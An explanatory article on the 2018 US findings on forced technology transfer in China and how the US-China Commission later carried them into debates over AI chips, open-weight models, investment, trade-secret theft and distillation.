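# The 2018 US findings on forced technology transfer in China, and their use in arguments about AI

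## What did the 2018 investigation find, and how strong was its evidence?

On March 22, 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements and acts against unfair trade practices abroad, published the results of a seven-month investigation of China. USTR concluded that the Chinese government pressed American companies to give up technology, steered Chinese investment into US technology firms, and supported hacking to steal trade secrets. These findings became the legal basis for the tariffs that started the trade war between the two countries. They have since appeared in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), largely through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress.

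Forced technology transfer occurs when a foreign firm hands over technology because a government requires it or makes market access depend on it. This usually happens in a joint venture, a company that a foreign firm and a local partner own together. The local partner helps manage the company and sees how the work is done, so it can gain know-how even if nobody copies a file.

### The legal test and the case

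Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR investigate and respond to unfair foreign trade practices. Under the provision it used against China, USTR had to decide whether a practice was "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdened or restricted US commerce, and then whether the United States should act. Congress defined "unreasonable" broadly, to include conduct that is unfair and inequitable even if it violates no international legal right of the United States. "Discriminatory" conduct includes treating American goods, services or investors worse than the foreign country's own.

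The statute has a harsher word, "unjustifiable", for conduct that breaches international rights. USTR's *Section 301 Fact Sheet* uses the word when stating the question the investigation set out to answer, but not in the conclusions. USTR could therefore condemn a practice without showing that China had broken a treaty. *Tricks of the Trade* (2018), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that if the conduct fell outside any trade agreement, the United States could argue that it was free to respond alone, without first going to the World Trade Organization (WTO). USTR's report does not discuss this point.

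President Trump asked for the inquiry in a memorandum of August 14, 2017, and USTR opened it four days later. China's commerce minister objected later that month. USTR held a public hearing on October 10, took two rounds of written comments and received about 70 submissions from companies, trade associations, law firms, think tanks and academics. USTR staff then wrote the report with help from dozens of experts across the administration. Section 301 is designed for one agency, here USTR, to gather the complaints, judge them and propose the penalty, so the 2018 report is more like a prosecutor's brief than a court's judgment.

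### The four findings

USTR's first finding was that China used ownership limits and official approvals to pressure foreign companies to transfer technology. At the time, China barred foreigners from some industries and admitted them to others only through joint ventures, often with a cap on the foreign share. For electric cars, two rules together could lead to a transfer, though neither explicitly required one. A foreign carmaker could own at most half of a company making cars in China, and 2017 rules required any maker of electric cars to show that it had itself mastered the technology for developing and producing them. Since the maker was the joint venture, the foreign partner could qualify only by putting its technology into a company that a Chinese carmaker half owned.

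In aviation, the pressure came from the customer, the state-owned planemaker COMAC, which wanted foreign suppliers of its C919 airliner to form joint ventures with Chinese firms. General Electric put avionics technology into an equally owned venture with AVIC, the state aviation group, though no published law required it to do so. The venture became a supplier to the C919.

Officials could also use licences and product approvals to press foreign companies for technology. For some products, a foreign company had to submit technical details to a panel of experts, which could include people with ties to the company's Chinese competitors. The rules were vague enough that officials could ask for a great deal, and an applicant who refused might be kept waiting for approval.

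The second finding concerned written law, specifically China's regulations on technology imports, in force since 2002. They applied when a foreign company licensed technology to a Chinese one. If use of the technology infringed somebody else's rights, the foreign licensor was liable. Improvements belonged to whoever made them, usually the licensee, and the licensor could not negotiate a different rule. For example, if an American firm licensed a battery process to a Chinese manufacturer whose engineers then made it cheaper, the American firm would have no claim to the improvement, but it would have to pay if a third party sued over the process. Two Chinese companies signing the same contract could settle both points as they liked. Because of this difference, USTR called the rules "discriminatory", a word it used for none of its other findings. It requested WTO consultations about them the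 day after it published its findings.

Third, USTR found that the Chinese state directed and financed the purchase of American technology companies. Its main evidence was Made in China 2025, a May 2015 plan to lead in ten advanced industries, including information technology, robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles. The plan aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025. In USTR's account, Beijing used such plans to tell companies which foreign technologies to look for, and state banks and funds supplied the money. In 2011, the state-owned group AVIC bought the Minnesota planemaker Cirrus and its designs from a willing seller. The purchase came before Made in China 2025 but fits the pattern, because a state-owned group was buying American technology in an industry that Beijing had already singled out. The report's executive summary mentions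 artificial intelligence only in its discussion of investment.

The last finding was that China conducted and supported intrusions into American computer networks to get commercial secrets. E&E News, in *Energy weighs on Trump's $60B China action*, highlighted the case of SolarWorld Americas, a solar panel manufacturer. According to USTR, Chinese hackers stole thousands of files in 2012 that revealed the company's inner workings. At the time, SolarWorld was seeking US trade penalties on Chinese solar producers, which it eventually won. In 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted officers of 3PLA, the signals intelligence branch of the Chinese military. USTR noted that in each case the hackers targeted an industry during a deal or dispute with China, when inside knowledge of the other side's position would be most useful.

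USTR made no findings on several other complaints. It listed China's competition law, its cybersecurity rules, and its recruitment of scientists and engineers from abroad only as matters for further inquiry. So the report contains no finding about people who take their knowledge with them to a new employer.

### How good was the evidence?

The licensing rules are the easiest part to check, because anyone can read them. How much harm they did is debatable, since a licensor who expects to lose the improvements can ask for a higher fee at the start.

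The evidence of hacking includes indictments, which name people, dates and victims, and which the Justice Department had to persuade a grand jury to approve. But the accused officers stayed in China and never faced trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them. The evidence that hacking was still a large problem in 2018 is weaker. Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal secrets for commercial gain, and in 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen steeply since the middle of 2014. USTR maintained that the intrusions had continued.

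Investment deals are public, but the state's part in them is harder to see. A Chinese company that uses a state loan to buy a firm in an industry the government favors may be following an instruction. It may also want the subsidy, or the firm itself. USTR often inferred that the state had directed a purchase because the purchase fit a government plan. That is reasonable evidence that the state encouraged the purchase, but rather weak evidence that it gave an order.

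The charge of forced technology transfer, which gave the affair its name, is also the worst documented. China's caps on foreign ownership were published, but the demands for technology mostly were not. Companies told USTR that officials made these demands orally, in private meetings, or left a Chinese partner to make them. Officials who wanted the technology had good reason to write nothing down, because China had promised when it joined the WTO in 2001 not to make approval of foreign investment depend on technology transfer. But there would also be few documents if such demands were rare, so the lack of them is weak evidence either way.

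USTR filled the gap with confidential accounts and surveys by business associations. In the 2017 member survey of the US-China Business Council, a trade group, 19 percent of respondents said they had been asked to transfer technology to China. Of those companies, 33 percent traced the request to the central government and 25 percent to a local government. At most 58 percent of them, or about 11 percent of all respondents, therefore traced a request to the state. The other requests presumably came from Chinese business partners, some of which will have been state-owned and others ordinary companies seeking better terms.

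These numbers could be too low, because companies that depend on Chinese licences have good reason to keep quiet, even in an anonymous survey, and companies that stayed out of China because of the demands would not be in the sample. They could also be too high, because an association's members know that their answers will be used for lobbying. The surveys also count a firm that refused a request and kept its licence the same as one that gave up its best process. They are good enough to show that a noticeable minority of firms faced official pressure, but not how much technology they transferred because of it.

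In its fact sheet, USTR estimated that China's policies harm the US economy by "at least $50 billion per year" and credited the figure to an interagency team of subject matter experts and economists. The fact sheet gives no method or range. It also doesn't divide the total among the four findings, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from hacking. A week later, the Congressional Research Service could cite only the fact sheet for the number.

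USTR nevertheless relied on the estimate when it proposed tariffs on a list of goods with an annual trade value "commensurate with the harm". A 25 percent duty on $50 billion of imports collects at most $12.5 billion, and its cost to China depends on how far Chinese sellers cut their prices or lose sales. Tariffs on $50 billion of imports are therefore not equivalent to $50 billion of harm. The estimate is best read as an official judgment that the harm was large.

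### Forced or voluntary?

Beijing rejected the findings. At WTO meetings it also challenged the use of Section 301, the South China Morning Post reported in *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more than a trade imbalance*. In a September 2018 white paper, the Chinese government argued that foreign and Chinese companies had cooperated under voluntary contracts and that both had profited.

Some American economists were sympathetic to part of this. Nicholas Lardy of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2018 that the case for widespread force was weak. He said foreign companies had chosen to enter China, often through joint ventures that no rule required, because they expected to make money there. He also noted that China's license fees and royalties for foreign technology had reached almost $30 billion in 2017, nearly four times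 the level of a decade earlier, which would be surprising if China simply took the technology it wanted. The payments show that a large legal market in technology existed, but not whether sellers got the price they would have got without official involvement.

Lee Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite view in writing for the same institute that June. Branstetter accepted that forced transfer was a real problem and objected mainly to broad tariffs as the remedy.

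Much of this dispute is about the word "forced". Almost every joint venture in China was voluntary in the sense that the foreign company could have walked away. But whether a condition attached to an offer amounts to pressure depends on what the other party was already entitled to. If China owed foreign investors nothing, asking for technology in return for access was bargaining, however demanding the terms, and not coercion. After 2001, however, China was bound by its own promise to keep technology transfer out of investment approvals. An official who then reintroduced the condition was demanding technology in return for something the firm should have had without it. This argument works well against demands by officials, but it does little against a private Chinese partner who asks for technology in a negotiation, as partners do everywhere.

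One reply to Lardy is that the United States could lose from these deals even if every one was voluntary, because the firm that signs does not bear all the losses. In a hypothetical case, an American firm enters a joint venture and gains 10 from access to the Chinese market, but its technology strengthens a Chinese rival, which later costs the firm 4. The firm still comes out 6 ahead, so it signs willingly. But five other American companies compete with the same rival, and each loses 3. Their losses total 15, which leaves the country 9 worse off.

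It gets worse if all six American companies receive the same offer and the effects simply add up. Each is better off by 6 if it signs, whatever the others do, so they all sign. Each then loses 3 to every one of the other five deals and finishes 9 below where it would have been had nobody signed. No official needs to threaten anyone. (The example leaves out American buyers, who gain if the stronger Chinese rival sells to them cheaply.)

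The fullest attempt to use data to test whether the real losses look like this is a working paper that Choi and Shin wrote with two colleagues and summarize in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (2025). They matched balance sheets and patents for American and Chinese firms. Chinese companies that formed joint ventures with foreign multinationals grew faster, and their patents came to resemble their partners' patents. In industries with more foreign investment, Chinese firms with no joint venture also grew faster and became more technologically advanced. American firms in the same industries did worse in size and innovation.

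These three patterns are correlations, and Choi and Shin call the patent result only "suggestive" of technology diffusion. Foreign companies may have picked the most promising Chinese partners, or invested most in industries where China was about to do well anyway. Choi and Shin therefore built a two-country growth model in which firms choose whether to form joint ventures and how much to innovate. They fitted the model to these patterns and used it to estimate what would have happened if the United States had shut down joint ventures in 1999.

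In the model, US welfare rises by 1.2 percent. Consumption falls at first, because American firms lose Chinese profits and cheap labor, but rises later as China catches up more slowly. American innovation also rises. Joint ventures make a new invention worth more by giving access to the Chinese market and worth less by creating a risk of leakage, and in the long run the risk of leakage has the larger effect.

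A total ban is still not the best policy. Restricting joint ventures only in industries where America was far ahead raises welfare more than a ban does, though it reduces innovation somewhat because firms have less reason to build a large lead. Choi and Shin also tried a rule under which a firm must compensate other American companies for the profits they lose because of its joint venture. In the invented example, the firm would owe 15 on a gain of 6, so it would turn the deal down. Under that rule, firms form fewer joint ventures, and banning the rest makes the country poorer.

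The results depend most on the date of the ban. The same ban in 2025 lowers US welfare by 0.7 percent, because China has closed much of the technology gap by then. There is less left to leak, and the lost profits outweigh what the ban protects. In the example, if each competitor loses 1 instead of 3, the country has a net gain of 1 from the deal.

Choi and Shin treat American firms as choosing joint ventures freely, knowing that technology will leak. Their result would hold even without official pressure, so it doesn't prove that USTR was right about force. They mention the pressure, citing executives' remark that "voluntary is the new mandatory", but write that China has not explicitly mandated joint ventures since it joined the WTO. That is too broad, because the written cap for cars was still in place after the 2018 report. The model also leaves out third countries. If Volkswagen or Toyota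 had taken the place that an American carmaker gave up, much the same technology might have reached China anyway, and the gain of 1.2 percent would be smaller.

The study supports the claim that a government can have good reason to limit transfers its own companies want to make, as long as the technological lead is large and the other companies that hold the technology do not supply it instead. This claim is narrower than USTR's and more useful for policy.

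The companies in these cases gave up designs, processes and engineers' experience. In AI, much of the value is in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on part of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights.

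## How has the US-China Commission carried these findings over to AI?

The Commission first took up USTR's findings in November 2018, in a report about trade. Over the next eight years it warned about AI many times, but relied less and less on those findings. Some of its main arguments about AI do not depend on them.

### An adviser without powers

Congress created the Commission in October 2000. Its mandate, restated alongside its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), is to examine what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security, and to recommend laws or other action. Mike Kuiken, now the vice chair, told ChinaTalk in the interview *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created it while debating China's entry into the WTO and permanent normal trade relations. Congress approved both, he said, but wanted somebody to monitor China and the executive branch.

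Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the twelve commissioners. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. For its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), it heard from 50 expert witnesses, and all twelve members approved the text.

The Commission cannot set tariffs, block purchases or ban exports. Its recommendations are not binding, and lawmakers take up some and ignore others. Its staff also publish papers, which do not state the Commission's position.

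The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, describes the Commission as known for a "generally hardline stance". This is partly because Congress asks the Commission for risks to national security, which gives it little reason to dwell on cheaper goods, shared research or the profits of American exporters. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats does little to correct this when both parties distrust China.

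Beijing seems to regard the Commission as a participant in American policy. In July 2021 it sanctioned Carolyn Bartholomew, then the Commission's chair, in response to American sanctions over Hong Kong. Her inclusion is only modest evidence, because the same list included the China director of Human Rights Watch, who held no government post.

### From trade to the military, 2018 to 2020

The Commission's 2018 annual report has a chapter on tools for dealing with China's economic policies, including Section 301. The chapter is not about AI, and it uses the USTR findings as USTR intended, to justify action on trade. The Commission also suggested that Congress look into a "non-violation" case at the WTO, in which a country complains that another has deprived it of benefits it had reason to expect. The complaining country does not have to prove that the other broke a rule, so such a case would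 have suited demands for technology that officials made orally and never wrote down.

Six months later, in May 2019, Sean O'Connor, an analyst on the Commission's staff, published *How Chinese Companies Facilitate Technology Transfer from the United States*. The paper draws on the 2018 report and describes six methods: direct investment, venture capital, joint ventures, licensing, cyber espionage and the recruitment of talent. The first five fall under USTR's four findings, since direct investment and venture capital both belong to the finding on investment. USTR had made no finding on recruitment.

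O'Connor's list also leaves out the question of force. USTR had to decide whether a practice was unreasonable or discriminatory, while O'Connor includes a method if it can transfer American technology to China, whether or not anyone applied pressure or broke a law. This makes the list much easier to apply to AI, where a Chinese fund might buy a small stake in a willing startup. But the list then covers both an investor who never sees the startup's code and a hacker who steals it, which call for very different responses.

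In June 2019 the Commission held a hearing on AI, new materials and new energy, where two witnesses complicated the story of China catching up on American technology. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He said the United States kept structural advantages, especially in foundational layers such as chips and basic software. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology stressed how open AI research was and how much the United States gained from foreign researchers, many of them Chinese.

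Toner's point complicates any comparison with the 2018 cases. General Electric's avionics designs were secret until the company shared them with a partner, but in 2019 AI researchers routinely published their methods, often with the code. A Chinese engineer could read them without forming a joint venture, bribing anyone or stealing a password.

The Commission's annual report that November did cite USTR in its AI chapter, but about Made in China 2025, as evidence of Beijing's goals. Much of the chapter's case rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military work. Xi Jinping has chaired the party commission in charge of it since 2017. The Commission argued that the policy is so broad and opaque that ordinary academic collaboration and business partnerships with China might end up helping its military.

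This argument rests on a different idea of harm from USTR's. Suppose an American and a Chinese university work together on software that recognizes objects in aerial photographs, and publish everything. Section 301 would not apply, because no official demanded the work and no company lost a secret. But if the Chinese laboratory also works for the military, the project may improve the guidance of a drone.

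It is harder to say how much the collaboration adds. The military could have read the published paper anyway, so it gains only what papers leave out, namely the failed attempts, the tricks of training a model and the skills of the people involved. These can matter a great deal in AI, but their value varies from project to project, and a policy document in Beijing cannot show what it is for any particular one. Arguing from opacity is also a problem, because if a partner's lack of visible military ties may mean that the ties are hidden, no evidence could clear anybody.

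The remedies the Commission recommended in 2019 were fairly mild and would not have banned joint projects. It proposed an advisory board under the FBI where universities and federal agencies would meet twice a year to discuss academic espionage and how to protect sensitive research. It also recommended that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, study Chinese efforts to use students and researchers at American universities to acquire technology unlawfully.

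In 2020 the Commission's concern with universities widened into a warning about academic exchange in general. *Overseas Chinese Students and Scholars in China's Drive for Innovation*, a staff paper published that October, described how Beijing encourages Chinese scientists abroad to bring or send home what they learn. This warning was not based on the 2018 findings. Toner's objection also applies to it, because a rule that keeps out Chinese researchers stops some knowledge from leaving the United States but also keeps out knowledge that would have come in.

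### The race and the rented chip, 2024 and 2025

By 2024 the Commission was more concerned with who would develop the most powerful AI first than with how China might get American AI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of its annual report that year, opens by claiming that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power.

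The best-known result was the Commission's call for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program, after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence, which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and give the program the highest priority for supplies.

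This case rests on two claims, that the first country to build such a system would keep a lasting advantage and that China is also racing to build one. Neither depends on China having forced any company to hand over technology. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a later paper from the Commission's own staff, gives grounds to doubt the second claim. It notes that the Chinese term often translated as artificial general intelligence means broadly capable AI, and that Chinese policy ties it to aims such as higher productivity in manufacturing. It also describes a Chinese theory that leadership comes from wide adoption and steady improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. If that is right, the United States might build such a system first and find that China had been pursuing a different goal.

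In 2025 the Commission held a hearing, "Made in China 2025—Who is Winning?", on the plan that had been USTR's main evidence on investment. The proposals that followed, however, were mostly about enforcement. Of the ten key items in the Commission's *Recommendations* from that year, one is in a classified annex, and none of the other nine mentions the 2018 report. They instead name two 2018 laws, one that strengthened the government's review of foreign investment and the Export Control Reform Act, which is the basis for export controls.

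The Commission's proposals on AI were about chips. It wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in controlled advanced chips, to detect those that smugglers divert to China. It also wanted to replace a "sell" model with a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use chips above a certain performance level only through the cloud. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and report suspected military use or spying.

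Once General Electric's know-how was inside a Chinese joint venture, nobody could take it back, and tariffs could not change that. Renting out chips addresses this problem because a cloud company can close a customer's account. But the company cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, so the plan depends on someone identifying customers who should not have access before they download a model.

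### Chinese models in American use, 2026

*Two Loops*, the March 2026 staff paper, concerns technology moving in the other direction. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little for access. Luong describes two loops that follow from this. In the first, low prices and open weights attract users, who adapt the models and help improve them, which attracts more users. Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the second, cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, and developers use the data from that work to build better models.

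Luong's figures show that the models sell because they perform well at low prices. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of ability. It cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill), against $4.81 for GPT-5.2. China managed this with much less computing power. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Some of the low prices come from government support, such as offers by three Chinese regions to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half.

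Luong lists Llama 3 among the foundations of DeepSeek's R1 model. Meta had published Llama 3's weights, so DeepSeek could use this American technology without any forced transfer. Luong also credits Chinese laboratories with a central part in developing and refining the methods now advancing the field. One example is DeepSeek's role in popularizing large models that use only the relevant part of their parameters for each task. This account only partly fits Ding's testimony, because the American lead in chips lasted but protected the lead in models less than one might have expected in 2019.

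The Commission raised the same concern in its annual report, published on November 18, 2026. One of the report's two technology chapters covers data, and the other, *Silicon to Sovereignty*, covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission sees possible data and cybersecurity risks when Americans use Chinese open-weight models. It proposes independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for certain uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data.

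It also wants fuller disclosure of where models come from. That may be harder to carry out, because a company can adapt a Qwen model and sell it under another name, and the buyer may not know the model is Chinese.

The Commission proposes to amend the Export Control Reform Act. A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sale does not displace manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The test concerns scarcity in the United States, not what the Chinese buyer would do with the chips, so an exporter could pass it easily in a year with spare factory capacity.

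The proposal on personal data is closer to the reasoning behind limits on joint ventures. It would bar data brokers from transferring certain sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of China or other foreign adversaries, even if the consumer had agreed. Overriding consent makes sense if some of the harm falls on others, as it does when a company's joint venture strengthens a rival of every other American firm in the industry.

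| Document | Warning about AI | Use of the 2018 report | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 annual report, trade tools | AI not the subject | Supports action on trade | WTO case alongside other trade tools |
| May 2019 staff paper | AI exposed to six methods of acquisition | Source on how technology reaches China | None in the Commission's name |
| 2019 annual report | Civilian AI work may help China's military | Cited on Made in China 2025 | FBI advisory board for universities, federal study |
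| October 2020 staff paper | Academic exchange carries knowledge to China | No USTR finding to build on | None in the Commission's name |
| 2024 annual report | China may reach the most powerful AI first | Argument does not need it | "Manhattan Project-like" program |
| 2025 annual report | China evades controls on AI chips | Absent from the public key recommendations | Chip tracking, renting instead of selling |
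| March 2026 staff paper (Luong) | Chinese open models spread worldwide | Argument does not need it | None in the Commission's name |
| November 2026 annual report | Chinese models in sensitive American uses | Proposals do not need it | Security assessments, capacity test for chip exports |

### Losing technology or depending on it?

For AI models, the Commission's main worry has roughly shifted from losing American technology to depending on Chinese technology, as the table suggests. That description is too simple for technology in general. The Commission's 2018 annual report already had a chapter on Chinese equipment in communications networks, and in 2024 the Commission recommended limits on imports of advanced humanoid robots from China.

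In 2025 the Commission proposed banning imports of energy storage systems with remote monitoring if they were made by Chinese companies or used technology licensed from them. USTR's 2018 complaint about licensing concerned the other direction, the terms on which Americans licensed technology to China.

The Commission still worries about losing American technology to China. The 2026 report's chapter on data has "Steal" and "Buy" in its title. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission also told Congress that China's military is trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that export controls keep it behind. In AI, this fear of loss is now about chips, which the Commission wants to keep from going to China. It has also come to fear dependence on Chinese models, and wants them checked before they enter the United States.

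Depending on an open-weight model also differs from depending on a drug ingredient, which Americans would run out of if China stopped selling it. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its weights, every copy that Americans had already downloaded would keep working, and users would miss only the later versions. That could still hurt, because models become outdated within months. The Commission noticed the possibility when China proposed its own export controls on frontier models, which the Commission's *All Announcements* page for November 2026 calls a "new tool" in the technology competition. Hidden flaws in a model are a separate worry, which would remain even if the supply were perfectly secure.

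The two fears can also point to different policies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) combined them in a report on Chinese open-weight models. It compared the models to Huawei's network equipment and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is true, protecting American models better would also weaken the Chinese ones that American companies are adopting. If Luong is closer to the truth about how much Chinese laboratories contribute themselves, American companies would still be offered good Chinese models at a quarter of the price even if the United States stopped every leak.

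## Does AI technology reach China through the same channels?

How much the United States could gain by stopping leaks depends on how its AI technology gets to China. Four things determine whether a route resembles the 2018 cases: whether the Chinese state compelled or directed the transfer, whether the owner agreed to it, what was transferred, and how much it mattered. No AI route matches the 2018 findings on all four. The findings did not include distillation, the route that now causes the most friction.

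### Joint ventures and market access

USTR described companies giving up technology in order to sell in China, but the leading American AI labs mostly do not sell there. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that, for national security reasons, it offers no commercial access to its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China in July 2024. Microsoft, a partial exception, said at the time that business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, from data centers outside the country. Under that arrangement, customers pay for a model's outputs while its weights stay abroad.

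Chinese rules would also make entry hard. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the state's content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials could use these reviews to ask for technical details, as they did with product approvals before 2018, but they have had little chance to ask the leading American labs, which are outside the market.

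Cloud computing, which the 2018 report singled out, comes closest to AI. China did not let foreign companies run cloud services there themselves, so they had to work through a Chinese company that held the licence and supply it with technology under contract. Microsoft worked through 21Vianet. Amazon worked through Sinnet, and in 2017 sold it equipment for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). China began to relax its limits on foreign ownership in a few cities in 2024.

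If an American lab ran a frontier model under the older arrangement, the weights would be stored on machines that a Chinese company operated. That could be a more complete transfer than most joint ventures, because General Electric's partner still had to learn how to build avionics, while anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. But Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent became China's leading cloud companies without such a partnership, ahead of Sinnet and 21Vianet, which had one. The cloud rules therefore probably did more to keep foreign companies out than to teach their Chinese partners.

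US policymakers now worry that Chinese developers can use cloud services to rent American chips in data centers outside China. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) recommends a bill that would let the Commerce Department restrict this access as it does exports. Chinese customers can rent the chips without any American company having to hand over its designs.

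AI partnerships in China tend to put Chinese models into American products. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. The Chinese state influences such deals because its rules make a Chinese model the easier choice. Alibaba may learn how Apple fits a model into a phone, but it does not get an American frontier model. The licensing rules that USTR condemned also have little to apply to, since the leading labs do not license their closed models to Chinese companies.

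### Investment in both directions

The 2018 finding on investment was about Chinese money in American companies. According to the Rhodium Group, Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, as Beijing limited the capital leaving China and Washington tightened its reviews of foreign investment.

American politicians then began to worry about American money in Chinese companies. In a February 2024 report, *The CCP's Investors*, the same House committee found that five American venture capital firms had put at least $3 billion into Chinese companies in critical technologies, about $1.9 billion of it into AI. These investors voluntarily supplied money, advice and contacts, but had no AI models to hand over. Such support can matter a great deal to a young company, but it is hard to show that it was decisive, because Chinese startups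 could also raise money at home. DeepSeek, the lab that alarmed Washington most, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research.

Treasury rules in force since January 2, 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others. The rules ban investments in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, and require investors to report investments in those trained with between 10^23 and 10^25. Stricter rules apply to military and surveillance uses.

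By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. An investment in a company building such a model would therefore need only a report, unless one of the stricter rules applied. In December 2025 Congress wrote the outbound program into law and told Treasury to widen it.

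The case for such rules resembles the economic case against some joint ventures, because a deal can benefit both parties and still hurt other American companies. But China receives capital and business experience rather than technology, so the comparison with USTR's finding is loose.

### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI technology was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Ding copied internal files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The secrets concerned the chips, network cards and software that Google's data centers use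 to train large models. A rival with these secrets would still have needed to build the computers and train a model, but could have skipped years of design work.

While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level.

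A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had been troubled that the thefts prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October of that year.

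Even a conviction for espionage would not have proved that Beijing directed the theft, because the offense depends on what the thief intended or knew, not on whether a foreign government asked for anything. Beijing had set up talent plans to attract people with Ding's skills, and the acquittal does not prove that it had no interest in such material.

The theft probably did not help Chinese AI much. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The government continued to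 treat the case as a foreign policy matter. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing.

Ding's case is closer to the recruitment of scientists and engineers, on which USTR made no finding, than to the SolarWorld hacking. The owner did not consent in either case, but the accused SolarWorld hackers were military officers, while Ding was an employee who had a password and planned a business.

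### Research collaboration

Joint research is usually voluntary and intended for publication. Will Knight of *Wired* examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found that 141, or just under 3 percent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, 134 of 4,497 papers did, also about 3 percent.

Joint papers are therefore a small part of the field. Banning them would do little to protect the most valuable methods of the leading American labs, which increasingly do not publish those methods.

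Researchers can bring more knowledge to China than papers do, though China now trains many researchers itself. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. Roughly a quarter had studied or worked in the United States, but more than half had never left China to study or work. The first group's American experience may have been important, but Chinese universities had evidently become good enough to staff much of a leading lab.

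### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

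They were more careful about the state's role, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from direction. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official and company documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), similarly found that government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distill American models. USTR's evidence on investment also showed government encouragement but not orders.

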